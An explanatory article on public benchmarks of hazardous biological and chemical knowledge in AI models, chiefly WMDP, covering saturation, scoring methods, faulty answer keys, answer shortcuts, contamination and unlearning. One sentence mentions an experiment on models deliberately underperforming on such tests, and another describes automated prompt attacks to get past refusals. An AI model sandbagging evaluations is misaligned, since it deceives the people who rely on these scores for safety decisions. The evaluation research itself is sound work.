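# Saturated public tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge in AI models

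## What the tests measure and what saturation means

Companies that build large language models test new models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Most of these tests are sets of questions on virology, laboratory methods and toxic chemistry, and a few are practical software tasks. Public papers describe some of the question sets, including WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), whose questions anyone can download, and the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are not public. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human specialists on the publicly described sets. By mid-2025 they had clearly passed the specialists on most of them, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), and people in the field had begun to call the tests saturated. The word covers at least three conditions,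 which have different implications for risk.

Developers have promised to run tests of this kind through their own policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results. Under the company policies, often called safety frameworks, a developer adds protections such as tighter security or stronger filters on the model's answers once a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Anthropic added such protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 on the ground that it could no longer clearly rule out the dangerous capability, which is a weaker finding than showing that the model has it.

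### Proxies and rule-out tests

The most direct test would ask how to make a weapon, but nobody can safely publish one because the questions and answer key would be useful to an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, give this as their reason for testing related knowledge instead. They sort knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science that anyone may know, expert knowledge that borders on weapons work, and weapons knowledge itself. Their questions come from the middle level and cover precursors, neighbours or components of weapons knowledge. This kind of test is a hazardous-knowledge proxy, a substitute for questions the testers prefer not to write down.

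Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and gave them to two openly available models. Both models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, and the scores on the two sets remained similar after the researchers altered the models to remove hazardous knowledge. This is some support for using the public questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, but both models were fairly small and dated from 2023, and the withheld questions did not test laboratory work.

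Proxies are more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A model that cannot answer peripheral questions about a subject probably lacks the core knowledge, but one that answers them all may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. This is the reasoning behind rule-out tests, in which failure is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability but a pass settles little. McCaslin and colleagues give an example with invented figures, in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Because the test is much easier than helping with real experiments, a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has that ability, so the developer must test further.

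A low score can also come from poor prompting, or from safety training that makes the model decline the questions, so it doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the knowledge. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes another problem with what it calls the "one-directionality" of these tests: as models pass the easy ones, companies build harder ones, and models could match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions.

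### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Companies and governments ultimately want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with their other resources, such as the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some writers use the word for any gain in human performance, while safety researchers mean gains that create or amplify risk. A question set cannot measure uplift in either sense, because no person is using the model. To measure it, researchers have to run a trial in which some people work with the model and others work without it.

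The size of the uplift also depends on the user's expertise. In the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares suggest that someone with basic university biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers, while a specialist mostly gains speed and breadth. A model with a given test score could therefore provide quite different amounts of uplift to these three kinds of user.

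Part of the gap between a score and uplift is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot easily put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "we can know more than we can tell", and argues that language models can recover some of this knowledge from the decisions experts make. Other tacit knowledge is physical skill. Someone who has never used a pipette may measure badly or contaminate the tip, however good the advice they are given. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge and note that multiple-choice questions generally do not test it. A written test can cover unpublished knowledge, but only what an experienced scientist could say if asked. Ho and Berg also think that sceptics may overstate the importance of somatic knowledge, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it well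 above the other obstacles to making a weapon.

### Question formats

The most common format is the multiple-choice question with four options, where random guessing scores 25% on average. A model that can answer half the questions without guessing, and guesses the rest, would score 62.5% on average. To correct for guessing, subtract 25 points from the score and divide by 0.75. A score of 87% then corresponds to answering about 83% of the questions without guessing. The correction assumes that guesses are random, but a model may do better than chance if the options contain an answer shortcut, a feature such as length or wording that lets it pick the right option without the knowledge tested.

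Select-all-that-apply questions are much harder to answer by guessing. If one or more of five statements can be true, there are 31 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time when only a perfect selection earns the mark. These questions are also hard for people who know the subject. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time. People with considerable expertise can therefore score low on such a test.

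In the open-answer format, the model writes its own reply, and a person or another model marks it against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but the marking introduces its own errors. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that human markers disagree, rigid rubrics reject correct answers in unexpected units, and automated markers favour answers from their own model family. Some test designers have found select-all questions harder than open ones, because fluent writing in an open answer can hide gaps in a model's knowledge.

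All three formats usually involve a single exchange. An agentic task has many steps, which the model carries out with tools such as code, search or design software. In a 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio contrasts the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers single-turn conversations, with SecureBio's newer tasks, which have a model write working scripts for laboratory jobs. Guessing hardly affects scores in such tasks. The software around the model matters a great deal because, as Chan and colleagues observe, it can make the whole system much more capable than the model alone, so an agentic score measures the model and its tools together.

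### Expert baselines

To interpret a model's score, testers often compare it with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test. They recruit people with relevant training, give them the questions under set conditions and summarize their results, usually as an average. Each step involves choices. McCaslin and colleagues want a report to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how long they had, what resources they could use and what incentive they had to try hard. If participants are rushed or bored, the baseline is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is.

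"Expert level" can mean different things in different tests because the conditions vary. The Planned Obsolescence essay describes a UK AI Safety Institute test in which biology PhD students spent an hour on each question and could look up anything online. In a troubleshooting test by the research organisation FutureHouse, the human participants could use tools and the models could not, which favoured the humans.

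Whether a model beats the experts also depends on how their scores are summarised. If four specialists score 30%, 35%, 40% and 55%, their average is 40%, so a model that scores 45% beats the average but not the best specialist. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement outside biology, has at least two experts attempt each task after hours of paid preparation and uses the best attempt as the baseline, which is stricter than using the average.

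*Measuring what Matters* (2025) found a human baseline in only 146 of the 451 papers on language-model tests that it classified on this point. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) judge that the methods behind existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "super-human" performance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three.

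### Three senses of "saturated"

A test may be saturated because models are near its ceiling, the highest score it allows. The ceiling can be below 100%. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 95%. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on several biology tests, including WMDP's, level off well below 100% for this kind of reason.

People also call a test saturated when all the leading models have passed the threshold for concern, which is often the expert baseline. This can happen well below the maximum score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model in the original results scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists.

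Or the test may no longer separate one model from the next, because the gaps between them are smaller than the error in the scores. To tell whether this has happened one needs the size of the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the testers might have written. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score is then

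√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions. At a score of 87% the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13/1,273), or about 0.9 percentage points. The chemistry part has 408 questions, and at 78% the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/408), about 2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives roughly 85% to 89% in biology and 74% to 82% in chemistry.

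A comparison of two models has to allow for the error in both scores. Miller's rule is to square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. For two models near 78% on the chemistry questions, this gives a standard error of 2.9 points for the difference, so a gap of less than about 5.7 points could be chance. Models tend to miss the same questions, so an analyst who has both models' answers to each question can narrow this margin, to about 4 points if the correlation between the answers is 0.5. The two published averages alone are not enough to make this correction.

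The formula can also make a test look more precise than it is. Miller found that when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the true standard error could be three times the simple one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the method usually gives error bars that are much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It can also give impossible values, as when the interval for a score of 98% on 100 questions extends above 100%. Rankings often ignore these problems. In a re-analysis of a public comparison of models, *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistical software library, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

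The three conditions can occur separately. The table shows three possible outcomes, each with a different mark for concern, for two leading models taking a hypothetical 1,000-question test with a faultless answer key. The margin is the gap that chance alone could plausibly produce, calculated using Miller's rule for separate averages.

| Scores of the two models | Mark for concern | Near the ceiling? | Past the mark? | Unable to separate the models? |
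|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 97% | 99% | Yes | No | No: gap of 3 points, margin 1.8 |
| 55% and 65% | 40% | No | Yes | No: gap of 10 points, margin 4.3 |
| 50% and 52% | 60% | No | No | Yes: gap of 2 points, margin 4.4 |

A mark of 99% would be unusual, but a developer might choose it for a test of textbook facts. The models at 50% and 52% show what Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call stagnation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They use "saturation" only for tests on which the top models are statistically alike and close to the highest score anyone has observed, and they say that reaching human level is not enough. By their measure, nearly half of 60 widely used language-model tests were saturated, though the result for any single test is less certain than that figure suggests. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, which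 would raise the error on WMDP's biology questions from 0.9 points to about 5.6. When they used the full number instead, the order of the tests barely changed, but fewer than one in five tests kept the same grade on their five-step scale of saturation.

People in biosecurity use "saturated" more loosely. In his talk, Cai treats models outscoring experts and tests being "pretty much saturated" as the same thing. Ho and Berg at one point exclude the Virology Capabilities Test from the saturated tests, but later call the publicly described tests, which include it, "essentially entirely saturated". The distinction matters in practice to developers. If two models score 55% and 65% against a threshold of 40%, the test can no longer rule anything out, but it still shows which model knows more and whether the next one has improved.

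## WMDP and the other public multiple-choice tests

WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,987 cover cybersecurity and the rest cover biology and chemistry. When it came out in March 2024, AI companies kept most of their tests for dangerous knowledge private, and each test covered only a few specific ways a model might be misused. Li and colleagues wanted a public test that could measure hazardous knowledge in any model and let researchers compare methods for removing it. WMDP has lost much of its value for measuring hazardous knowledge but is still useful for comparing removal methods.

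### Construction and filtering

The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 each. The writers were academics and technical consultants from a consortium that included the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. They began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and wrote questions about what the attacker might need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality.

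In a separate process to remove dangerous material, the writers dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material. Outside lawyers advised on whether publication complied with US export controls.

This filtering limits what a high score can show. In the launch version, the largest biology category was research on viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy, and nearly a third of the chemistry questions tested general knowledge. Li and colleagues also say that some biology topics consist mainly of information a low-skilled person could readily find online. A model that answers those questions correctly may help such a person little more than a search engine would.

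In April 2024, Li and colleagues cut 489 of the test's original 4,157 questions: 247 in biology, 238 in cybersecurity and 4 in chemistry. According to the project's change notes, copied on the software index ecosyste.ms, some biology questions had too little potential for misuse, as people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pointed out, and some cybersecurity questions were too long. The same update fixed formatting and text-encoding faults. Because it removed about one in six biology questions, scores from the launch version are not strictly comparable with later ones.

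### Biology scores since 2024

The human baseline usually quoted for the biology questions is about 60%, which corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers after correcting for guessing. A score this low is not very surprising, because the questions range from laboratory methods to the history of weapons programmes and few specialists work on all of these subjects. A language model trained on much of the published literature has an advantage on a test this broad.

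Models had already passed this baseline when the test came out. Li and colleagues reported 65.5% for Zephyr-7B and 76.3% for Yi-34B, two freely downloadable models from 2023 that were well behind the best commercial systems. For a developer that used the human baseline as its threshold for concern, the biology questions were useless from the start for ruling out danger.

OpenAI's o1, a late-2024 model that reasons at length before answering, scored about 87%. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports 90.9% in biology, the highest score compared here, and 87.3% in chemistry. xAI ran these tests with its safeguards switched off, so refusals should have had little effect on the scores. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports slightly lower scores in both subjects for xAI's next model.

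| Model or group | Biology score | After correction for guessing | Chemistry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | about 60% | about 47% | |
| Zephyr-7B (launch version) | 65.5% | 54% | |
| Yi-34B (launch version) | 76.3% | 68% | |
| o1 | about 87% | about 83% | |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9% | 88% | 87.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 87% | 85.3% |

The small drops from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, 0.9 points in biology and 2.0 points in chemistry, are probably due to chance. By Miller's rule for two separate averages, chance alone could plausibly produce gaps of 2.3 and 4.7 points. If the two models' answers have a correlation of 0.5, those margins shrink to about 1.6 and 3.3 points, still larger than the drops. The cybersecurity questions do separate the two models. Grok 4.6 scored 90.1% on them and Grok 4.5 scored 83.2%, a gap of 6.9 points compared with a chance margin of about 2.1.

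xAI describes Grok 4.5's biology and chemistry results as "solid but sub-threshold dual-use knowledge" and infers that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained. Since 90.9% is far above the human baseline, the company's threshold must be something other than that baseline. The card's section on biology and chemistry does not state a threshold score for WMDP, so a reader cannot tell how close the model came. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) used stronger language about an earlier model, calling its "expert-level biology capabilities" the area of highest concern. The two descriptions are compatible if exceeding experts and crossing the threshold are different things, but a reader who saw only one of them could come away with quite the wrong impression of the other.

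GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored a reported 84.8% on 400 WMDP questions. The score was the baseline for an experiment on whether a model can score low on purpose. It is a poor guide to whether Astra knows less biology than Grok 4.5, because the margin of error with 400 questions is about 3.5 points either way and more than half of the full WMDP set is about cybersecurity. The mix of subjects in the sample could matter more than the difference between the models.

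### Wrong answer keys

Lennart Justen, a co-author of WMDP, compared it with other public tests in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025). He gave eight biology tests to 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each test ten times per model. Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the error from having a limited number of questions or correct faults in the questions themselves.

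Scores levelled off well below 100% on three of the tests: the biology parts of WMDP and MMLU (a general exam covering dozens of academic subjects), and PubMedQA (which asks yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research papers). Justen suspects that errors in the tests are part of the cause.

His other results make this explanation more plausible. Over the same period, the best score on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold, and several models matched or passed experts on the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models were evidently still improving at biology while their scores on the three older tests stopped rising.

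Gema and colleagues (2024) found such errors in MMLU when they rechecked a sample of its questions by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?*. In the sample, 57% of the virology questions had faults, including wrong answer keys and unclear wording. They estimated that about 6.5% of questions across the whole exam had errors. A test can therefore be reasonably sound overall but very unreliable in the subject most relevant to biological weapons.

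The evidence for WMDP is more indirect. Even a perfect model loses points where the answer key is wrong, so Grok 4.5's score of 90.9% suggests that at most about 9% of the biology key is wrong. The share could be higher if the model matched some wrong answers in the key by luck, or because it had seen the published answers during training. Grok 4.5 also scored about four points higher than o1, which came out during the period Justen studied. Differences in how the two models were run may explain some of that gap, but part of the apparent ceiling in 2025 was probably due to gaps in the models' knowledge.

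Specialists could estimate a test's real ceiling by rechecking the questions that all the best models miss, especially those where the models choose the same "wrong" option. Such agreement would not prove that the answer key is wrong, since models trained on similar text can share a mistake. Until someone does this for WMDP, it will be unclear whether a biology score of 91% is two or nine points below the ceiling.

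### The effect of the scoring method

Li and colleagues did not ask their models to write an answer. They gave each model the question and its four options, then looked at the probability that the model assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next thing to write. The letter with the highest probability counted as the answer:

answer = the letter k in {A, B, C, D} with the largest p(k | question and options)

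Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.28, C 0.22 and D 0.20. The likelihood method records its answer as A, even though the model is close to guessing. This method takes little compute, gives the same result each time and prevents the model from declining to answer. It also prevents the model from working through the question before choosing, which matters little for a simple fact but more for a question that requires a calculation or several steps of elimination.

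Most companies now test models by letting them reason and then write an answer. The score depends on how much reasoning the tester allows and how the software picks out the final choice. Justen found that asking a model to think step by step made little difference on his biology tests. Built-in extended reasoning usually helped in the two models he examined for this, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So a likelihood score probably understates what a modern reasoning model can do, though the gap will vary with the model and the questions.

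A model asked for written answers can also refuse, so testers need a refusal correction, a rule for scoring questions that the model declines to answer. A model that declines 10% of the questions and gets 90% of the others right scores 81% if refusals count as wrong, 83.5% if each refusal gets the quarter-point expected from a random guess, and 90% if the tester leaves refusals out. That nine-point spread is larger than most of the differences between leading models on this test.

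These choices make it risky to compare figures from different companies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents Beam, an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters. The WMDP chemistry scores reported for Beam and its comparison models range from 58.6% to 78.2%, using the likelihood method. Reported scores for Amazon's Nova models are between 63% and 71%. After the correction for guessing, the lowest of these scores, 58.6%, corresponds to knowing about 45% of the answers, compared with 83% for Grok 4.5.

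Some of that gap may come from how the tests were run rather than from what the models know. The Beam comparison and xAI's tests used different models and different methods, and only testing the same model both ways could separate the two effects. Whatever the cause, the chemistry questions are not saturated for every model. Grok 4.5 may be near their ceiling, but a model that scores 60% or 70% has plenty of room to improve, and a ten-point gap between two such models is far too large to be due to chance. The developer of a weaker model can still use the test to learn whether its next version knows more chemistry, provided it runs the test the same way both times.

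### Measuring whether knowledge has been removed

Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to test whether unlearning works. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses some of its knowledge. Developers usually guard against misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusals with carefully worded prompts. A model that no longer had the hazardous knowledge would be of little help even then.

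They also published a method, first called CUT, which retrains the model to keep two quantities small. One is a forget loss, computed on hazardous scientific papers and computer code, and the other is a retain loss, computed on ordinary text from Wikipedia:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Both losses concern the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To find the direction of change, the researchers prompted the original model to act first as a novice in a hazardous subject and then as an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The forget loss is the average squared distance between the new model's activations on hazardous text and the original activations shifted in this novice direction. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the new and original activations on ordinary text. The constant α sets the weight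 given to preserving the rest of the model. In April 2024 the team replaced CUT with a simpler version, RMU, that performed about as well.

CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a check on general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. For Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and the MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%. The MMLU check is needed because damaging the whole model would also lower its WMDP score. Another method, LLMU, cut Zephyr-7B's biology score by only six points but reduced its conversation rating from 7.33 to 1.00.

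A model can also score low and still contain the knowledge, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on half of the questions to predict the right answers from the altered model's activations, then tested it on the other half. It did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that the model had lost more than the ability to pick the right letter. They also tried an automated attack that searches for prompts to get past a model's refusals, but on only two questions. The attack extracted the answers from the original Yi-34B within 50 steps and got only gibberish from the altered one after 2,500.

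The method removed much of Zephyr-7B's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which it should have kept because both have many legitimate uses. Because of this kind of loss, the team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge and used the chemistry questions only for measurement.

It hardly matters for this work that the best commercial models score near the maximum, because researchers compare a model before and after a change and are mainly interested in scores near the bottom of the scale, around 25%. They also tend to use small models, which start well above 25% and well below the maximum. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a newer method, UUE, on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B. UUE produced lower WMDP scores than RMU in both biology and cybersecurity, with slightly higher MMLU scores, so researchers can still use WMDP to distinguish a better removal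 method from a worse one.

Results on such small models may not carry over to the largest ones. A good score after unlearning also does not guarantee that the change will last. Li and colleagues found that their method did not stop open-weight models from relearning the hazardous material, because anyone with a copy of the parameters can train the model further.

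## Whether the models had seen the questions

Anyone can download WMDP and most of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from FutureHouse, with the answers included. A model could therefore score highly on either test by recalling the answers. Contamination explains such a score only if the questions and answers were in the model's training data, the model learned some of the answers from that data, and it would do worse on equally hard questions it had never seen.

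Outsiders can rarely check whether the questions were in a model's training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that companies often do not disclose the sources of this data, which can amount to a considerable share of the internet. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites studies in which exposure to fairly small amounts of test material, copied or reworded, raised scores. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), a study using general tests such as MMLU, began with 14 openly available models and dropped four after detecting contamination.

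### Four ways to get a question right

Contamination in the strict sense means that a model has memorised which option goes with which question. Such a model has learned little that it could use outside the test. A model can also reach a right answer without working it out in three other ways, which have different implications for risk.

The model may have been trained on the scientific paper behind the question. Li and colleagues say that many of WMDP's biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model that learned a fact from such a paper has the knowledge the test is meant to measure, and could pass it on to a user. Li and colleagues add, however, that a model that has merely memorised a concept may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands it.

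If the testers allow web searches, the model may look up the answer during the test. Finding the source paper is at least realistic, since a user could have the model do the same, but finding a copy of the test makes the score meaningless. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of giving models the source. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Even models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology did well when given the abstract.

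Some tests measure how well a model can look things up. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, uses obscure database entries for some questions so that models cannot answer from memory. Prior knowledge of the source would invalidate those questions, but it is what WMDP measures.

The remaining possibility is a shortcut in the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites an extreme case in which a decision tree, a chain of yes/no rules, got almost 80% on a well-known test of truthfulness without reading the questions. But a model that picks the right option without seeing the question has not always used a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might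 infer that the question was about recycling and answer that question, which takes real knowledge. The paper counts a question as having a shortcut only if models get it right from the options alone and their guess at the missing question is wrong.

### The audit of WMDP's biology questions

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published an audit of shortcuts in WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also gave three openly available models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. These scores are not far below the human baseline of about 60%, set by people who could read the questions.

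All three models got the same 405 questions right in this way, or 31.8% of the set. If they had guessed at random, they would have shared only about 20. If their successes were unrelated, models with these accuracies would have shared about 179, so the three were evidently responding to the same features of the options. They are unlikely to have been recalling the test. The best of them, Llama 3.3, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, which is why O'Brien and colleagues included it.

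They then built two stricter versions of the test. One drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. On those, the three models' accuracy from the answer options alone works out at between 27% and 34%. That is close to chance, though partly because of how the researchers chose which questions to drop.

The other version never shows the model the options together. The researchers present the question with each of the four answers in turn and compute how probable the model finds that answer:

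score(answer) = log p(answer | question) / length of the answer

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length keeps short answers from having an advantage, since every extra word lowers the total probability. Some questions make no sense without a list of options, such as those where one option is "all of the above". The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 of these and removed them, leaving 1,076.

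O'Brien and colleagues ran seven small models on every version. The table gives five of them.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 answerable from the options | The other 868 | 1,076 without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
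| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Across all seven models, scores fell by 8 to 10 points on the 868 questions and by 16 to 26 points without options. Llama 3.1 dropped from well above the human baseline to slightly above it on the 868 questions, and to well below it without options. (The human baseline comes from the ordinary version of the test, so people might also score lower on the stricter ones.)

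These falls probably overstate the effect of shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues did not check whether models had inferred the missing question from the options, so some of the 405 may test real knowledge. Questions that three models can answer from the options alone are also likely to be easier, and dropping easy questions lowers any model's score. In the version without options, a model cannot compare answers or rule any out, and it may know the fact but expect the answer to be worded differently.

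Shortcuts in the way the options are written could largely explain a score of 60%, but not one of 90%. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% on the full set. Even if it got all of the 405 questions right through shortcuts alone, it would still have needed to answer about 87% of the other 868 correctly. By the same calculation, o1, which scored about 87%, would have needed at least 81% on those questions.

The audit also suggests that general practice with multiple-choice questions does little to raise scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own model further on nearly 99,000 questions from MMLU, and its score on the 868 questions rose by about two points. The model had already seen many multiple-choice exercises, so one without that practice might gain more.

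There is weaker evidence of shortcuts in WMDP's cybersecurity questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined how a model's accuracy on individual questions changed when researchers tried to undo an unlearning method. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose and 14% of the 7 where it did not. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is real, some apparently recovered knowledge in unlearning research may be a recovered ability to guess.

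### Ways to detect contamination

The easiest method is to use a marker string, often called a canary, which is a unique run of characters that a test's creators place in its files. Developers can search their data for the marker and discard any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the marker, it has very probably trained on the file. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that this works only if developers look for the marker, and that it does not stop a developer who wants to train on the test. The method also misses questions copied to another web page without the marker. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), which lists four widely used general tests without a marker, including MMLU, the practice is not widespread.

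Researchers have also looked for traces of the test in the model itself. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on, so an unusually high probability for a question's exact wording may be a sign that the model has seen it. *Excess Separability* reports that methods based on this idea do little better than chance when the seen and unseen texts are otherwise alike. One detector that used a model's internal activations scored 54.0 for texts that had appeared once in training and 51.9 for texts that had appeared twice, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Detectors can look much better if the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, because a program can then tell the two groups apart without using the model. If a test may have appeared in the training data only a few times, a negative result from such a detector is therefore very weak evidence that the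 model has not seen it.

Another approach is to reword the questions or rearrange the options and see whether the score falls. It should fall if the model memorised the original wording, but not if the model knows the subject. But a model may have trained on reworded copies too, and then its score would not fall despite the contamination. Rewording can also make a question harder by accident, so a small fall is weak evidence of memorisation.

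If a private set of questions is as hard as the public set, a model that does much better on the public set has probably seen its questions. The 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld from WMDP look well suited to this test. However, their comparison used models from 2023, before WMDP came out, so it cannot reveal contamination. Running current models on the withheld questions would be much more informative. With only 122 questions and scores near 87%, a model's public score would have to be about six points higher than its private score to rule out chance.

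Testers can also write new questions. Li and colleagues suggest drawing them from papers published after a model's training cutoff. *ResearchBench* (2025), which tests models on scientific discovery tasks, compared results on papers published after July 2024, later than the cutoffs of most of the models, with results for the whole of 2024 and found them very close. This check relies on the cutoff dates that companies report, and new papers can be harder or easier than old ones.

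Most of LABBench2's questions are new, and models scored 26% to 46% lower on it than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the task. Laurent and colleagues also replaced multiple choice with open answers and made models find papers and open files for themselves, and they attribute the fall to these changes. Scores would also have fallen if models had memorised LAB-Bench, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. LABBench2's questions are now public too, so models trained from 2026 onwards may have seen them.

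A cleaner design is to use a matched twin, a second set of questions written to the same specification as the first. *Excess Separability* recommends publishing one with every new test. It cites GSM1k, a later twin of a popular set of school mathematics problems, as evidence that twins are useful and that making one afterwards is costly.

Nobody appears to have published a contamination test of current frontier models on WMDP, LAB-Bench or ChemBench, a large set of chemistry questions. For WMDP, the errors in the answer key could be used to build such a test with little work. If specialists identified the faulty questions, a model that had learned the key would tend to choose the wrong answers that the key marks as correct, while a model relying on its knowledge of biology would not. Some models may choose those answers because they share the question writers' mistakes, so the comparison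 should include models from before WMDP's release in March 2024.

### Scores on questions the models could not have seen

The best available evidence on WMDP comes from those older models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year before WMDP came out. It scored 81.6% on the launch version of the biology questions, so a model could score far above the human baseline without having seen the test. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 72.4% in O'Brien and colleagues' audit, probably hadn't seen it either. *ResearchBench* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, though Meta released it in July 2024 and later stages of training may have used newer text.

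That leaves a rise of about nine points between GPT-4 and Grok 4.5. Contamination could account for all of it, since a model that could answer 82% of the questions without having seen them and had memorised half of the rest would score 91%. It could also account for none of it, because the later models reason before they answer, were tested on a revised set of questions and may have more knowledge of biology. Contamination therefore matters little to the conclusion that models have more of this knowledge than the people who set the baseline, but it could easily change the order of the leading models, which are only a few points apart.

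For the chemistry questions, it is harder to rule out that models scored higher because they had seen the questions. GPT-4 scored 59.7% before the questions were published, and Grok 4.5 scored 87.3% afterwards. Better models and better test methods probably explain much of the rise, but no pre-publication score shows that a model could get close to 87% without having seen the questions.

Scores have also risen on material that was never fully public. Models have outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg note that its questions are meant to be impossible to find online. Newer models have also done better on tasks that the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics built from unpublished laboratory data. Models could not have made these gains by recalling a published answer key. They have become better at biology, and that is enough to explain why scores on the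 public tests rose over the same period, even without contamination.

This still does not rule out that memorisation raised scores on the public tests. A model can be better at biology than its predecessor and also have memorised part of WMDP, and its score on a virology troubleshooting test would not reveal the memorisation. The private tests also cover different skills, so they cannot show what a model would have scored on WMDP or LAB-Bench without exposure to the questions. The models with the highest scores are the most recent ones, whose developers collected training data after the questions had been online for a year or more.

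The usual remedy is to withhold some questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a common arrangement in which researchers publish one set for quick experiments, keep another private and replace questions over time. In the strictest form, developers submit a model to the testers' server and never receive the questions. However, outsiders cannot check a private answer key for mistakes. They also cannot use private questions to develop safeguards, and Li and colleagues made WMDP public partly to allow such work. Replacing questions makes scores from different years harder to compare.

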